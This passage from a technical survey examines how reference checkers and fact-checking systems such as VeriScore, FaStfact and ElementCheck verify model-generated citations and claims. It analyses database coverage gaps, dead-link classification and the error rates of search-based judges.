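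*CiteAudit* is strict about titles and lenient about authors. Its instructions allow differences in capitals, punctuation, spacing and hyphenation, but reject a title if any content word is added, removed, substituted or reordered. It would therefore reject both the ECNM pair that the experts accepted and a title without its subtitle.

*CiteAudit* argues that existing tools often fail when references depart from a clean standard format. GPTZero's checker wrongly flagged 623 of 3,586 clean database entries (17%) but 1,358 of 2,889 correct references from real papers (47%). GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the clean entries but 1,379 of the references from papers (48%). Formatting probably explains some of this difference, but the two sets also contain different works, and not every model did worse on the references from papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 94% of the clean entries and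 26% of the references from papers. *CiteAudit*'s own system had much more consistent error rates, 3.8% and 5.2%, though its developers also set the rules for labelling the references.

### Trying more than one query

Since each kind of query fails for different reasons, an obvious remedy is to try several. Suppose a checker searches for the quoted title, then for the title and surname without quotation marks, and finally for the whole reference. If these find an indexed work with independent probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, all three miss it with probability

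0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09

The best single query misses 30% of indexed works, and the three together miss only 9%. If another 10% of works are not in the index at all, the total share missed is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.09 = 0.181

or 18.1%. More rewording can reduce the second term, but it cannot bring the total below 10%.

It is optimistic to assume that the three queries fail independently, because a misspelt title affects all of them. In the worst case, the second and third queries find only works that the first has already found, and the checker still misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 37%. The most useful extra query therefore omits the suspect field, for example by using the author, year and journal when the title may be a translation.

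### Is a real work with wrong details a fabrication?

A better query may find a real work whose authors, year or title differ from those in the reference. *CiteAudit* calls such a reference fake if any essential field differs from the record by more than it allows. One argument for this is that wrong author names credit people who did not do the work, and a wrong identifier can send readers to a different paper. Language models also produce such errors by filling in plausible details, so someone studying the models may reasonably want to count them. Li and colleagues also call a reference to a real paper "hallucinated" if one field is wrong, even if the year is only off by one, but they warn against treating bibliographic errors as evidence of misconduct.

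İlter counts a reference to an identifiable work with a changed title or author's name as a metadata error rather than a hallucination, because the work exists. The high error rates in older bibliographies support this view, since a stricter definition would count many references written before chatbots existed as hallucinated.

The strict definition also makes the verdict depend on what databases record. In the scheme used by Li and colleagues, an invented page number is labeled "hallucinated" if a database lists the correct one and only "potential" if none does.

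İlter's answer is better for an existence check, because flagging a real work cited with the wrong year is a false negative if the question was whether the work exists. Wrong details deserve a separate count. But it takes judgement to separate a real work with wrong details from a fabricated one. İlter himself classified one reference as fabricated because its author list was invented and its title had been extended, although its arXiv identifier was correct and would have led a reader to a real paper, Self-Refine.

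The published rate depends heavily on the definition of a fabrication. The 13 fabrications İlter found are 0.14% of the references he could check. He also found 41 real works with faulty identifiers and four with altered titles or names. Counting these would raise the rate to 0.64%.

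## What search indexes leave out

A search cannot find a work that is not in its index, and coverage ranges from nearly complete to below 10% depending on the kind of work.

### How a work gets into an index

General web engines such as Google and Bing find pages with crawlers, programs that open a page, follow its links, and repeat this on each page they reach. A crawler may never find a page that nothing links to, unless the owner submits the address. Crawlers also skip pages that require a login, pages whose owners ask crawlers not to visit, and pages that appear only after a visitor fills in a search form. A thesis that readers can reach only through a repository's search form may therefore be missing from Google even though it is free to read.

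Search engines also leave out pages they could find. In *Accessibility of Information on the Web*, Lawrence and Giles (1999) checked whether several search engines had indexed the sites on 2,500 random web servers. Sites with few incoming links were unlikely to be in any of the engines. This may be partly because a larger index is more expensive to run and slows down responses, while a fairly small one can answer most queries.

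Duplicate removal can hide a work too. Engines usually show one copy of near-identical pages, and scholarly databases merge the preprint and published versions of a paper. If a database merges two different works, one may disappear under the other's title. Works also drop out when a site closes or an engine shrinks its index. The number of pages that AltaVista, then a leading engine, reported in its index fell sharply at times between November 1998 and April 1999.

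Scholarly databases get their records in different ways, which leave different gaps:

| Index | Where its records come from | What it tends to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Crawling publishers' sites, repositories and university pages | Works with no web page, or with pages its software cannot read |
| Crossref | Publishers' deposits when they register DOIs | Works without a Crossref DOI |
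| OpenAlex | Crossref, the former Microsoft Academic Graph, repositories and other sources | Works absent from those sources |
| Semantic Scholar | Publishers, other databases and crawled papers | Small venues and much non-English work |
| PubMed | Biomedical journals and deposited articles | Most work outside biomedicine |

Legal databases have gaps as well: CourtListener, a free collection of American court decisions, lacks some real cases.

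### Small journals and the DOI

In *On the Open Road to Universal Indexing*, Chavarro, Alperin and Willinsky (2025) looked for 47,625 active journals in OpenAlex, a free database that many citation checkers use. All the journals use the free publishing software Open Journal Systems, and about nine in ten had published 500 articles or fewer. A journal counted as covered if OpenAlex recognised its ISSN, the code that identifies a periodical.

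| Journals | Share covered by OpenAlex |
|---|---|
| All | 71% |
| With Crossref DOIs | 97% |
| Without Crossref DOIs, and in neither Scopus nor the Directory of Open Access Journals | 41% |
| Almost entirely in English | 74% |
| In several languages, none of them English | 55% |
| From low-income countries | 47% |
| With 100 articles or fewer | 63% |
| With 1,001 to 5,000 articles | 82% |

A Crossref DOI mattered more than anything else. Crossref membership costs a small journal about $300 a year, plus $1 for each new article, although Crossref waives its fees for journals in low-income countries. The 71% probably overstates article coverage, because a journal counted if even one of its articles was indexed.

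The same data show that a broken DOI is weak evidence of fabrication. The journals' own records listed DOIs for 2,196,697 articles from 2020 to 2023, but Chavarro and colleagues could validate only 84% of them through the central DOI service. A checker who treated a broken DOI as proof of fabrication would have flagged about one in six of these articles. A search of Crossref alone would also have missed the 6% of working DOIs that came from other agencies.

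### Chinese articles, old and new

Low readership does not explain the gaps for China, though it might explain why the small journals above are missing. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,987 journals that Peking University Library lists as China's core journals. OpenAlex covered 734 of them, or 37%. According to Wanfang Data, a large Chinese database, those 734 had published about 6.45 million articles, and OpenAlex held 24% as many.

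With coverage of 24%, an empty result is almost no evidence of fabrication. Even if the query and matching never fail, it is only 1/(1 − 0.24), or about 1.3, times as likely for a fabricated article as for a real one. If the other 1,253 journals published about as many articles each and OpenAlex held none of those articles, its coverage of the whole list would be about 9%.

Coverage varies widely by subject. OpenAlex covered 70% of biology journals but 8% of literature journals. In medicine it covered 64% of the journals but only 19% of the articles in them, so finding a journal in OpenAlex does not mean a given article will be there.

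Some articles that seemed to be missing were in OpenAlex under incomplete records. Zhang and colleagues found 192,108 articles by DOI that a search by ISSN had missed, mostly because OpenAlex had no ISSN for the journal. A checker that filters by journal would miss them too. OpenAlex had also labelled most of the Chinese-language articles as English, so a filter for Chinese could exclude them.

Coverage was best for articles from 2000 to 2015 and notably lower for older and newer ones. The older articles come from a period when many journals appeared only in print. The shortage of newer ones is easier to explain, because more than 94% of the Chinese records came from Microsoft Academic Graph, which has closed, and OpenAlex has added few Chinese articles since. A reference to a 2023 article may therefore fail a check even when a reference to a 2010 article in the same journal passes.

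Language is only part of the explanation. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) notes that Indonesia ranked among the ten most productive countries in OpenAlex for 2022, in sharp contrast to other datasets. DOIs may account for this. Chavarro and colleagues found that journals were more likely to use Crossref DOIs in countries where very many journals use the same software, and Indonesia is probably one of them.

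### Small venues, theses, books and reports

Gaps also appear in computing, where search-based checks look most reliable. *Testing Our Foundations* collected 904 references that seemed to cite computing education venues but had not matched the records of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. Semantic Scholar returned no title match for 239 of them (26%). That percentage doesn't measure coverage, because every reference in the sample had already failed one check, and some may be garbled or invented. The researchers searched by hand repeatedly before deciding whether any of the 239 were fabricated.

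Coverage of theses, books and reports is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list to compare an index with. Microsoft's database contained only 12.9% of the dissertations Hug and Brändle looked for. OpenAlex started from that database's records, so it may have inherited the gap, though it also takes records from repositories. Ministry reports and small-press books often have no DOI, and Crossref cannot have a record of a work without one. A national library's catalogue, or the website of the body that issued the report, is a better place to look.

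Google Scholar probably covers such works better than the databases do, but Google does not publish a list of its contents, so researchers can only estimate what it holds. Chavarro and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that Google Scholar had up to 300 million records by 2019 and recovered up to 88% of the citations to well-known papers. Citations to a local report are probably harder to find.

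Google Scholar can also index a work but not show it in the search results. *The Role of Google Scholar in Evidence Reviews* (2015) compared it with Web of Science, a selective subscription database, on the searches behind several literature reviews. Google Scholar's title searches returned between 10% and 67% of the Web of Science results. The figure was 17% for the largest review, whose search had 4,310 results in Google Scholar, but Google Scholar shows only the first 1,000 results of any search. If the matching records were spread evenly through the list, the full list would have contained about 73% of the Web of Science results. The limit matters for a loose query made up of common words, but hardly at all for a search on one distinctive title.

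Very recent works may not be indexed yet. In 1999, Lawrence and Giles found that new or changed pages had a median age of 57 days, and a mean age of 186, when a search engine first indexed them. Engines are much faster now, but a scholarly database still adds a paper only after a publisher's deposit or a new crawl, so a failed search for a recent paper is worth repeating some weeks later.

### Estimating what two indexes both miss

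Searching a second index helps, but some works will be in neither. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, ecologists catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. The same method, called *capture–recapture*, can estimate how many works are missing from both indexes.

Suppose that index A holds 800 of a set of real works, index B holds 700, and 600 are in both. A then holds 600 of B's 700 works, or about 86%. If B's works are a fair sample of the whole set, A also holds about 86% of the whole set, which gives a total of

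N ≈ 800 × 700 / 600 ≈ 933

Together the two indexes hold 900 different works (800 + 700 − 600), so about 33 works are in neither. A checker who searched both would miss about 3.6% of the real works, even with perfect queries and matching.

This calculation assumes that a work in A is no more likely than any other to be in B. Real indexes rarely meet that condition, because they tend to favour the same famous works. Suppose that the set actually consists of 800 well-known works and 200 obscure ones. A holds 90% of the well-known works and 40% of the obscure ones, and B holds 80% and 30%:

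| | Works | In A | In B | In both | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 800 | 720 | 640 | 576 | 16 |
| Obscure | 200 | 80 | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 600 | 100 |

The totals for A, B and both are the same as before, so the formula still gives 933. But the true number is 1,000, and 100 works are in neither index, about three times the 33 that the formula implies. The well-known works increase the overlap, which makes each index look more complete than it is. A checker using both indexes would miss 2% of the well-known works and 42% of the obscure ones.

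The estimate can also be too high. If A specialises in medicine and B in law, they will share few works, and the formula will overestimate how many others are missing. Failed matches have the same effect. If spelling differences hid 20 of the 600 shared works, the estimated total would rise from 933 to 966, and the estimated number in neither index from 33 to 46.

Citation checkers often search Crossref and OpenAlex together. Much of the overlap between the two exists because OpenAlex takes records from Crossref. If Crossref returns nothing, an empty result from OpenAlex is therefore weaker evidence that a work does not exist than an empty result from an independent source would be. Works that neither index could hold, such as a typescript report in a single archive, do not affect the overlap.

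Researchers used this method early on to estimate the size of the web. *Searching the Web* (1999) describes a December 1997 study that compared the results of six engines for 575 queries, most of them from scientists. The overlap between the two largest engines implied a web of at least 320 million pages. HotBot covered 34% of those pages. AltaVista covered 28%, although Seltzer, Ray and Ray had written in 1997, "If you can't find it using AltaVista search, it's probably not out there."

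The 320 million was a lower bound because both engines favoured popular pages. Such estimates were also fragile. *How Large Is the World Wide Web?* (2004) discusses two experiments from almost the same time in 1997 whose results disagreed. For their 1999 study, Lawrence and Giles instead tested 3.6 million random internet addresses for web servers, counted the pages on a sample of the servers they found, and estimated that the web had about 800 million pages. No engine covered more than about 16% of them, and the 11 engines in the study together covered 42%. These percentages don't measure the coverage of Google or Bing today, but people were already treating an empty search as evidence of absence when the engines missed most of the web.

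Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, applied capture–recapture to Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search. They estimated that the web held at least 114 million scholarly documents in English, nearly 100 million of them in Google Scholar. That is about 87%, but the true share may be lower because 114 million is a minimum. The estimate excludes documents in other languages and those that exist only on paper.

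### Different tools, different days

Two checkers can disagree about the same reference even on the same day. Badalova and Mayr ran five tools on 104 references. Versions of their paper give different counts of the real ones, 71 in one and 84 in the version dated 28 July 2026, so even the standard they had checked by hand was not fixed. The July version gives these results:

| Tool | Databases it searches | Real references wrongly flagged, of 84 | Problem references missed, of 20 |
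|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 3 | 26 | 8 |
| Hallucinator | More than 8 | 40 | 3 |
| CheckIfExist | 3 | 46 | 1 |
| RefChecker | 5 | 48 | 0 |
| HalRef | 4 | 62 | 5 |

HalRef must have flagged at least 36 real references that HalluCiteChecker accepted. HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases and wrongly flagged the fewest references, so the number of databases doesn't explain the differences between the tools. Some of the other tools also compare authors, years and DOIs. Badalova and Mayr mention errors in reading PDFs and limits on access to the databases.

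Neralla and colleagues warned that the same tool may also change its verdict between runs, but they have yet to measure how often their own checker does so. Badalova and Mayr list inconsistent results among the weaknesses of current tools but report no repeated runs. It is therefore unclear how often verdicts change, though some changes should be expected because indexes grow and shrink, databases limit the number of requests, and search engines adjust results to the user's location and language. Recording the date, engine, location and exact query at least makes it possible for others to find out why a result differs.

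Repeating an older study may be impossible, however. Agrawal and colleagues labeled their titles using one of the Bing Search APIs. Microsoft announced on 12 May 2025 that it would retire these APIs (PPC Land, 2025), and shut them down on 11 August for both existing and new customers. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) mentioned reports that large customers such as DuckDuckGo would keep their access, but that does not help a researcher with a few thousand titles to check.

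Microsoft recommended a replacement called Grounding with Bing Search, in which a language model searches Bing and writes an answer. According to Microsoft's documentation, developers can't access the raw content the search returns, only the model's response, with links to the websites it used and to the Bing query. A program can therefore no longer count the results for a quoted title. It can ask a model whether the title exists, but the search was meant to avoid relying on a second model. A person could still open each Bing link and check, but that would take much more work.

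Google is restricting automated search too. According to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, users of its Custom Search JSON API have until 1 January 2027 to move to another service. The standard alternative searches no more than 50 websites, and anyone who needs the full web must contact Google about a separate product. PPC Land also reported that in September 2025 Google stopped, without notice, returning 100 results for a single query and now returns ten at a time. A study that examined 100 results for each reference would need ten times as many queries today.

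### Vanished pages and invented addresses

Models often cite web pages by address. When an address doesn't work, the model may have invented it, or the page may have gone offline. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared. The study tries to separate the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Its program requests each address and, if the request fails, looks for an archived copy from any date. If there is a copy, the address counts as "stale", meaning that the page once existed. Otherwise, it counts as "hallucinated".

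Across ten models and research agents, between 5.4% and 18.5% of the addresses were dead, and the study classified between 3.0% and 13.3% as hallucinated. The two research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, differed greatly:

| System | Dead | With an archived copy | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agent | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Google's research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

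These systems are now old, but the method is still useful. Its weakness is that the Wayback Machine is also an incomplete index. If a real page goes offline and the Wayback Machine never saved it, the method counts it as invented, which is the same false negative as a real thesis missing from a database. The study acknowledges this but still calls its rates "conservative lower bounds", which is not justified because unsaved pages push the rates up.

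A simple correction shows how much this could matter. If the archive holds a share w of the real pages that have vanished, then

invented addresses = dead addresses − (archived dead addresses / w)

With w at 0.8, the rate for OpenAI's agent falls from 3.5% to about 1.9%, and Google's from 13.3% to 12.0%. If w were about 0.65, vanished pages could account for every dead address from OpenAI's agent, while the rate for Google's would still be above 10%. Google's rate is therefore fairly robust, but OpenAI's depends heavily on how well the archive covers these pages, which nobody has measured.

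Four other OpenAI models with web search produced about 110 dead addresses in total, none of which had an archived copy. That is a small sample, but the archive should have saved at least a few if many had been real pages. Most were probably invented.

Telling whether an address is dead is also hard because many websites block automated requests. In a second test, between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's addresses returned an "access forbidden" code, mostly from the sites of academic publishers and similar services. The study did not count these as dead, and 99.7% of such pages were live when opened in a real browser. A simpler checker that counted every refusal as a failure would have made most of its errors on scholarly sources.

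Reddit, a discussion site that limits automated requests, supplied 18.2% of the addresses GPT-5.1 cited. The study counted them as live after spot checks by hand. Counting them as dead would have raised the model's rate of dead addresses from 8.5% to 26.7%.

urlhealth, a tool released with the study, leaves such cases undecided. It labels an address "likely hallucinated" only if the server reports that the page does not exist and the archive has no copy. It labels blocked requests, timeouts and other errors "unknown". In a test with three models, between 10% and 20% of the addresses received this label. In a sample of 600 of these unknown addresses, 89% were either live or blocked but accessible.

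## Checking factual statements against search results

Unlike a reference, an ordinary statement has no title to look up. A web search for it will usually return pages on the same subject even if it is false, so checking for an empty result doesn't work. Someone has to read the results and decide whether they support the statement.

Automated methods use a language model to check claims against search results. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes one such method, which rates a long answer by how many of its claims Google's search results support. Researchers still compare later systems with VeriScore.

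### How VeriScore works

A language model first extracts claims from the answer sentence by sentence. Each claim should describe a single event or state, with enough detail about time and place to identify it. The model sees up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so that it can replace "he" with a name. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an earlier Google-based method that extracted everything, included "3.2 is a number" among its claims.

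The program then uses each whole claim as a Google query and keeps up to ten results. For each result it stores the title, the link and the snippet, which is the short extract that Google shows with a link. It does not open the pages.

Finally, a language model compares the claim with these results. The claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it and contradict none, and as contradicted if a result contradicts any part. Otherwise it is inconclusive, because the results either don't cover some part or disagree about it.

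This rule makes detailed claims easier to miss. Song and colleagues divide "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." into the founding, the year and the place. If the results supported each part of a true claim with an independent probability of 0.9, they would support the whole claim with probability

0.9³ ≈ 0.73

and the method would miss about 27% of such claims. The real loss is probably smaller, since a page that gives the year often gives the place too.

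### Unsupported but rarely contradicted

To test the last step, Song and colleagues had three people judge 320 claims from models' answers against the search results.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive, some part not covered | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive, results disagree | 7 | 2.2% |

The three agreed on 41 of the 50 claims they all judged, so the task was reasonably well defined. But they were judging whether the search results supported a claim, so they could correctly mark a true claim as inconclusive.

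Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single category, "unsupported", because so few claims were contradicted. VeriScore has used the merged category since. Of the 144 unsupported claims in the study, the judges had marked only 9, about 6%, as contradicted. The other 135 were inconclusive, including 7 for which some search results supported a part of the claim that others contradicted. An inconclusive claim may be false, true but poorly documented, or too vague to check. Some reference checkers keep a separate verdict for unresolved cases, but VeriScore does not.

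Song and colleagues opened the pages behind the snippets for 15 of the inconclusive claims. This confirmed only one, that Google Angular, a programming framework, supports a technique called dependency injection. The snippet had left out a notice at the end of the page that named Google as Angular's maintainer. Two claims were too vague to check, including one about unnamed archaeologists who dug up Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon". Further searches on the remaining 12 found one weak contradiction.

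Eleven of the 15 sampled claims were still undecided after a person read the pages and searched again. If the rate of true claims in this sample held, about nine of the 135 inconclusive claims would prove true. That estimate is rough because the sample is tiny, and it is a minimum because a true claim that no page confirms would stay undecided. The study therefore can't show how many false negatives VeriScore produces.

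Song and colleagues also reviewed 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers, half of them supported and half unsupported. The supported claims read like sentences from an encyclopedia and closely matched the snippets. There was no direct evidence against any of the unsupported claims. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. VeriScore labelled it unsupported because no search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. Song and colleagues concluded that it is hard to tell whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination.

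### From verdicts to a score

VeriScore combines the verdicts with a formula called F1@K, which it takes from SAFE. Let |C| be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the search results support. Then

precision P = S / |C|

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

and the score is 0 if S is 0. K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall, so that a model cannot score well by stating one safe fact. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in all the models' answers to the same kind of prompt. For continuations of recent non-fiction books, K was 24.

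Suppose that an answer makes 30 claims, all of them true, and K is 24:

| True claims the search misses | S | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 24 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 40%, as might happen on an obscure subject | 18 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The answer is perfect in every row. The first six missed claims lower the score by 0.11, and the next six lower it by another 0.22, because each miss reduces recall as well as precision once S falls below K.

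Uneven search coverage can complicate comparisons between subjects. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 71.7 on online forum questions asking for simple explanations and 61.4 on forum questions about history. Song and colleagues conclude that a model's factuality varies with the task. They may well be right, but search snippets may also cover history less well, and the two causes can't be separated using the scores alone. Comparing models on the same questions is safer, though a model that gives less familiar facts will still lose points for them.

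The verdicts can also shape what a model learns to write. In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) used F1@K to choose training examples, checking claims against Wikipedia instead of Google. Their method favoured a sentence only if Wikipedia supported every claim in it. They note that "supported" means supported by Wikipedia, not necessarily true. Such training discourages false statements and also true ones that are missing from Wikipedia.

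### Why snippets miss true statements

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that the average search snippet had about 24 words, compared with about 7,054 for the average page. Ten snippets therefore give the judge around 240 words, often cut off mid-sentence.

Even when some snippets omit a well-known fact, others can show it because many pages state it. Suppose each relevant page has a 30% chance of showing the fact in its snippet. If ten pages state the fact, the probability that at least one snippet shows it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, assuming independence. If only one page states it, the probability is 30%. Rare facts are also often in tables, footnotes or late sections. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, list these among the places that snippets may not capture, and add that an ambiguous snippet can make a false claim look confirmed.

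A rare name makes a better query, however. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a model to rate its confidence in each claim and to search when it was unsure. Its final verdicts were right for 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 67.3% of medium-confidence ones and 80.4% of low-confidence ones. They explain that low-confidence claims often contain unusual names or technical terms, which narrow the search. Familiar claims can be harder to check. For example, a search for whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which makes the year easy to misread. The accuracy figures cover both true and false claims, so they are not miss rates.

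Links between facts can also be hard to check. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Snippets might confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory strengthened the reputation. A judge that requires support for every part would then have to call the claim inconclusive.

Other statements summarise more evidence than any search snippet could hold. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a changing world. Checking it would require figures from many sources and a definition of "competitive edge". A checker that found a page making the same assertion would probably label the claim "supported", even though the page would not establish whether it is true.

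A claim can also lose its context when a program extracts it from an answer. Fan and colleagues found this with code, where an answer may define a function and then use it, and a web search for that function alone will find nothing. So when an answer contains code, they judge the answer as a whole.

### Weighing passages that disagree

Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, replace the judge's single verdict with a probability. Every claim starts at 0.5. A language model estimates how strongly each retrieved passage supports or contradicts the claim, and the program combines the estimates. In their example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages are completely reliable, the probability that the claim is true is

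(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

FactReasoner assumes each passage has a 1% chance of being wrong, which changes the probability that the claim is true to 0.32. It can also account for conflicts between passages, so when a third passage contradicts the one that opposed the claim, the probability rises to 0.59.

If no passage is relevant to a claim, the claim's probability stays at 0.5, and Marinescu and colleagues call it "undecided". This label is more informative than "unsupported", but an undecided claim lowers the F1@K score as much as a false one, because FactReasoner counts a claim as supported only if its probability is above 0.5.

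Marinescu and colleagues also propose a measure that uses the probabilities directly, the average of −P log P over all claims. An undecided claim contributes about 0.15 and a certainly true one contributes 0. They state that the measure becomes infinite if all the claims are certainly false, but −P log P approaches 0 as P approaches 0. An answer whose claims are all certainly false therefore gets the same score as one whose claims are all certainly true.

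In the FactReasoner paper's experiments, the method correctly identified considerably more supported claims than VeriScore and two similar methods. The gain comes from making better use of the passages the search finds, so it can't help when the search finds nothing about a true claim.

### Reading whole pages

Opening the pages is an obvious remedy for short snippets. In FaStfact, by Wan and colleagues, a model first judges each claim from memory and skips the search if it is confident enough. For the remaining claims, the program downloads whole pages and gives the judge the most relevant parts. FaStfact labels "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" separately but counts both as unsupported in the score. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it still performs worse when information is scarce or behind a paywall.

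Human annotations of a 400-answer benchmark gave an average score of 0.792 on a modified F1@K. FaStfact came close at 0.780, while VeriScore gave 0.899 and SAFE 0.960. VeriScore and SAFE, which rely on search snippets, were therefore too generous on average, whereas many false negatives would have lowered their scores. However, errors can cancel out in an average, and the modified formula also depends on how many claims each method extracts.

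Fan and colleagues designed their judge for answers with citations. It searches up to five times for each claim, opening up to two web pages and one PDF each time, and stops when it has enough evidence. They tested it on about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the cited source supported the claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. Two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The difference between the judge and SAFE is only about seven claims, so it is suggestive at best. The judge also had a citation to identify the document it needed, which most statements lack.

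Fan and colleagues count a source as hallucinated if the judge cannot find it, unless the cause is a blocked page or another technical failure. Under these rules, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, hallucinated in 60.0% of cases without web search and 30.2% with it. Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations, so some of the sources counted as hallucinated may be real but hard to find.

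### Searching again for the missing part

*ElementCheck* (2026), by Wang, Du and colleagues, keeps each sentence whole and maps the links between the people, things and dates it mentions. If the map is simple, a model judges the sentence directly from ten search snippets. If the map has long chains or separate pieces, the model judges each link on its own. When the snippets leave some links unresolved, ElementCheck rewrites those links as new claims and searches again.

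Wang and colleagues tested these steps on 5,020 sentences from the benchmark that Wan and colleagues had built. Their figures for supported and unsupported sentences give both kinds of error:

| Judge and evidence | Supported sentences wrongly rejected | Unsupported sentences wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 snippets | 5.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 20 snippets | 3.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, extracts from 5 whole pages | 6.8% | 91.1% |
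| GPT-4o-mini, 10 snippets and new searches | 11.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full ElementCheck | 13.5% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.1, full ElementCheck | 33.0% | 20.2% |

Giving GPT-4o-mini more snippets or whole pages made it even more likely to accept unsupported sentences. Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material in the extra text interferes with the judgement. New searches aimed at the unresolved parts worked much better. They improved the balance between the two errors, mainly by catching more unsupported sentences, but doubled the share of supported sentences that the judge wrongly rejected.

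Reading whole pages may have helped Fan and colleagues' judge because it usually had a citation showing which document to read. A program without a citation has to choose pages from the search results, and reading more of the wrong page adds little.

On 2,468 sentences that both methods could judge, ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at separating supported from unsupported sentences. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, was 73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VeriScore. With three classes (supported, refuted and not enough information), ElementCheck did better, at 57.1% to 51.8%. Its advantage on these sentences was therefore in distinguishing refuted statements from unresolved ones, which VeriScore puts in a single category.

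### Lenient and strict judges

The table also shows how much depends on the model that reads the evidence. With the same procedure, GPT-5.1 caught far more unsupported sentences than GPT-4o-mini but rejected a third of the supported ones. The accuracy figures imply that people had marked about 80% of the sentences as supported. In 1,000 such sentences, about 195 would be unsupported, and the two judges would give these results:

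| Judge | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Measured share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 109 | 108 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 155 | 266 | 42% |

GPT-4o-mini's estimate is close to the true rate of 19.5%, even though half its flags are wrong, because its false flags and misses nearly cancel. GPT-5.1's estimate is more than double the true rate. Correcting a measured rate would require both error rates for the judge that produced it.

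Even these figures depend on the human labels being correct. The original benchmark's annotators could also mark a claim as lacking enough evidence, and Wang and colleagues count such claims as unsupported. If the annotators could find no evidence for a true statement, a judge that rejects it is therefore scored as correct.

Zheng and colleagues provide further evidence that snippet-based judging can reject too many claims. They scored methods on the same benchmark using macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. GPT-4.1 scored 70.7 when it judged claims from memory, but VeriScore scored only 60.9 with GPT-4.1 as its model. Yet VeriScore accepted 50% of the unsupported claims, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1 judging from memory. If both had judged the same claims, VeriScore could have scored lower only by rejecting more of the supported ones. The claims differed somewhat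 because each method extracts its own, but this is still the most likely explanation.

EAVer, the model that Zheng and colleagues trained, groups related claims and searches only when its confidence is low. It scored 74.1 and used about three searches per answer, while VeriScore used about 19. It still accepted 36% of the unsupported claims, about the same as *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor to VeriScore by Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues chose to reduce this error because it lets unsupported content pass as fact. They do not report how many supported claims EAVer rejects.

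## Search hits for works that do not exist

Programs that check factual statements often accept unsupported ones, and programs that check references can similarly accept works that do not exist. Accepting weaker evidence, such as a mention in another paper's reference list, would help them miss fewer real works, but fabricated works appear in reference lists too.

The earlier calculations assumed that a fabricated reference never produces a false hit. Let f be the probability that it does, and let r stand for c·q·m, the probability that the search confirms a real work. A hit is then r/f times as likely for a real work as for a fabricated reference, and an empty result is (1 − f)/(1 − r) times as likely for a fabricated reference as for a real work. With some made-up numbers, the trade-off looks like this:

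| Evidence the checker accepts | Real works confirmed (r) | Fabrications with a false hit (f) | Strength of a hit | Strength of an empty result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers' and library records only | 80% | 1% | 80 | 5 |
| Any mention of the title | 95% | 30% | 3 | 14 |

The lenient check misses far fewer real works, and its empty results are stronger evidence that a work is fabricated. But its hits are much weaker evidence that a work exists, and a checker who treats them as proof will accept three in ten fabrications.

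For references that a model has just generated, f can be very small. *GhostCite* asked 13 models for computer science citations and accepted those whose titles were more than 90% similar to a search result. Its researchers checked 400 of the roughly 165,000 accepted citations by hand, and all 400 were real, so the 95% upper limit on the share of accepted citations that were fake is about 0.75%. The program flagged about as many citations as it accepted, so f was probably below 1%. However, these references were new, so few other papers could have copied them yet.

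### How a fabricated reference gets a hit

A search engine that doesn't strictly enforce quotation marks may return a page about something else. Bing, for example, matched a title that a model had made up to a news headline about encryption. A program that only counts results will accept the title, though a person who reads the result probably won't.

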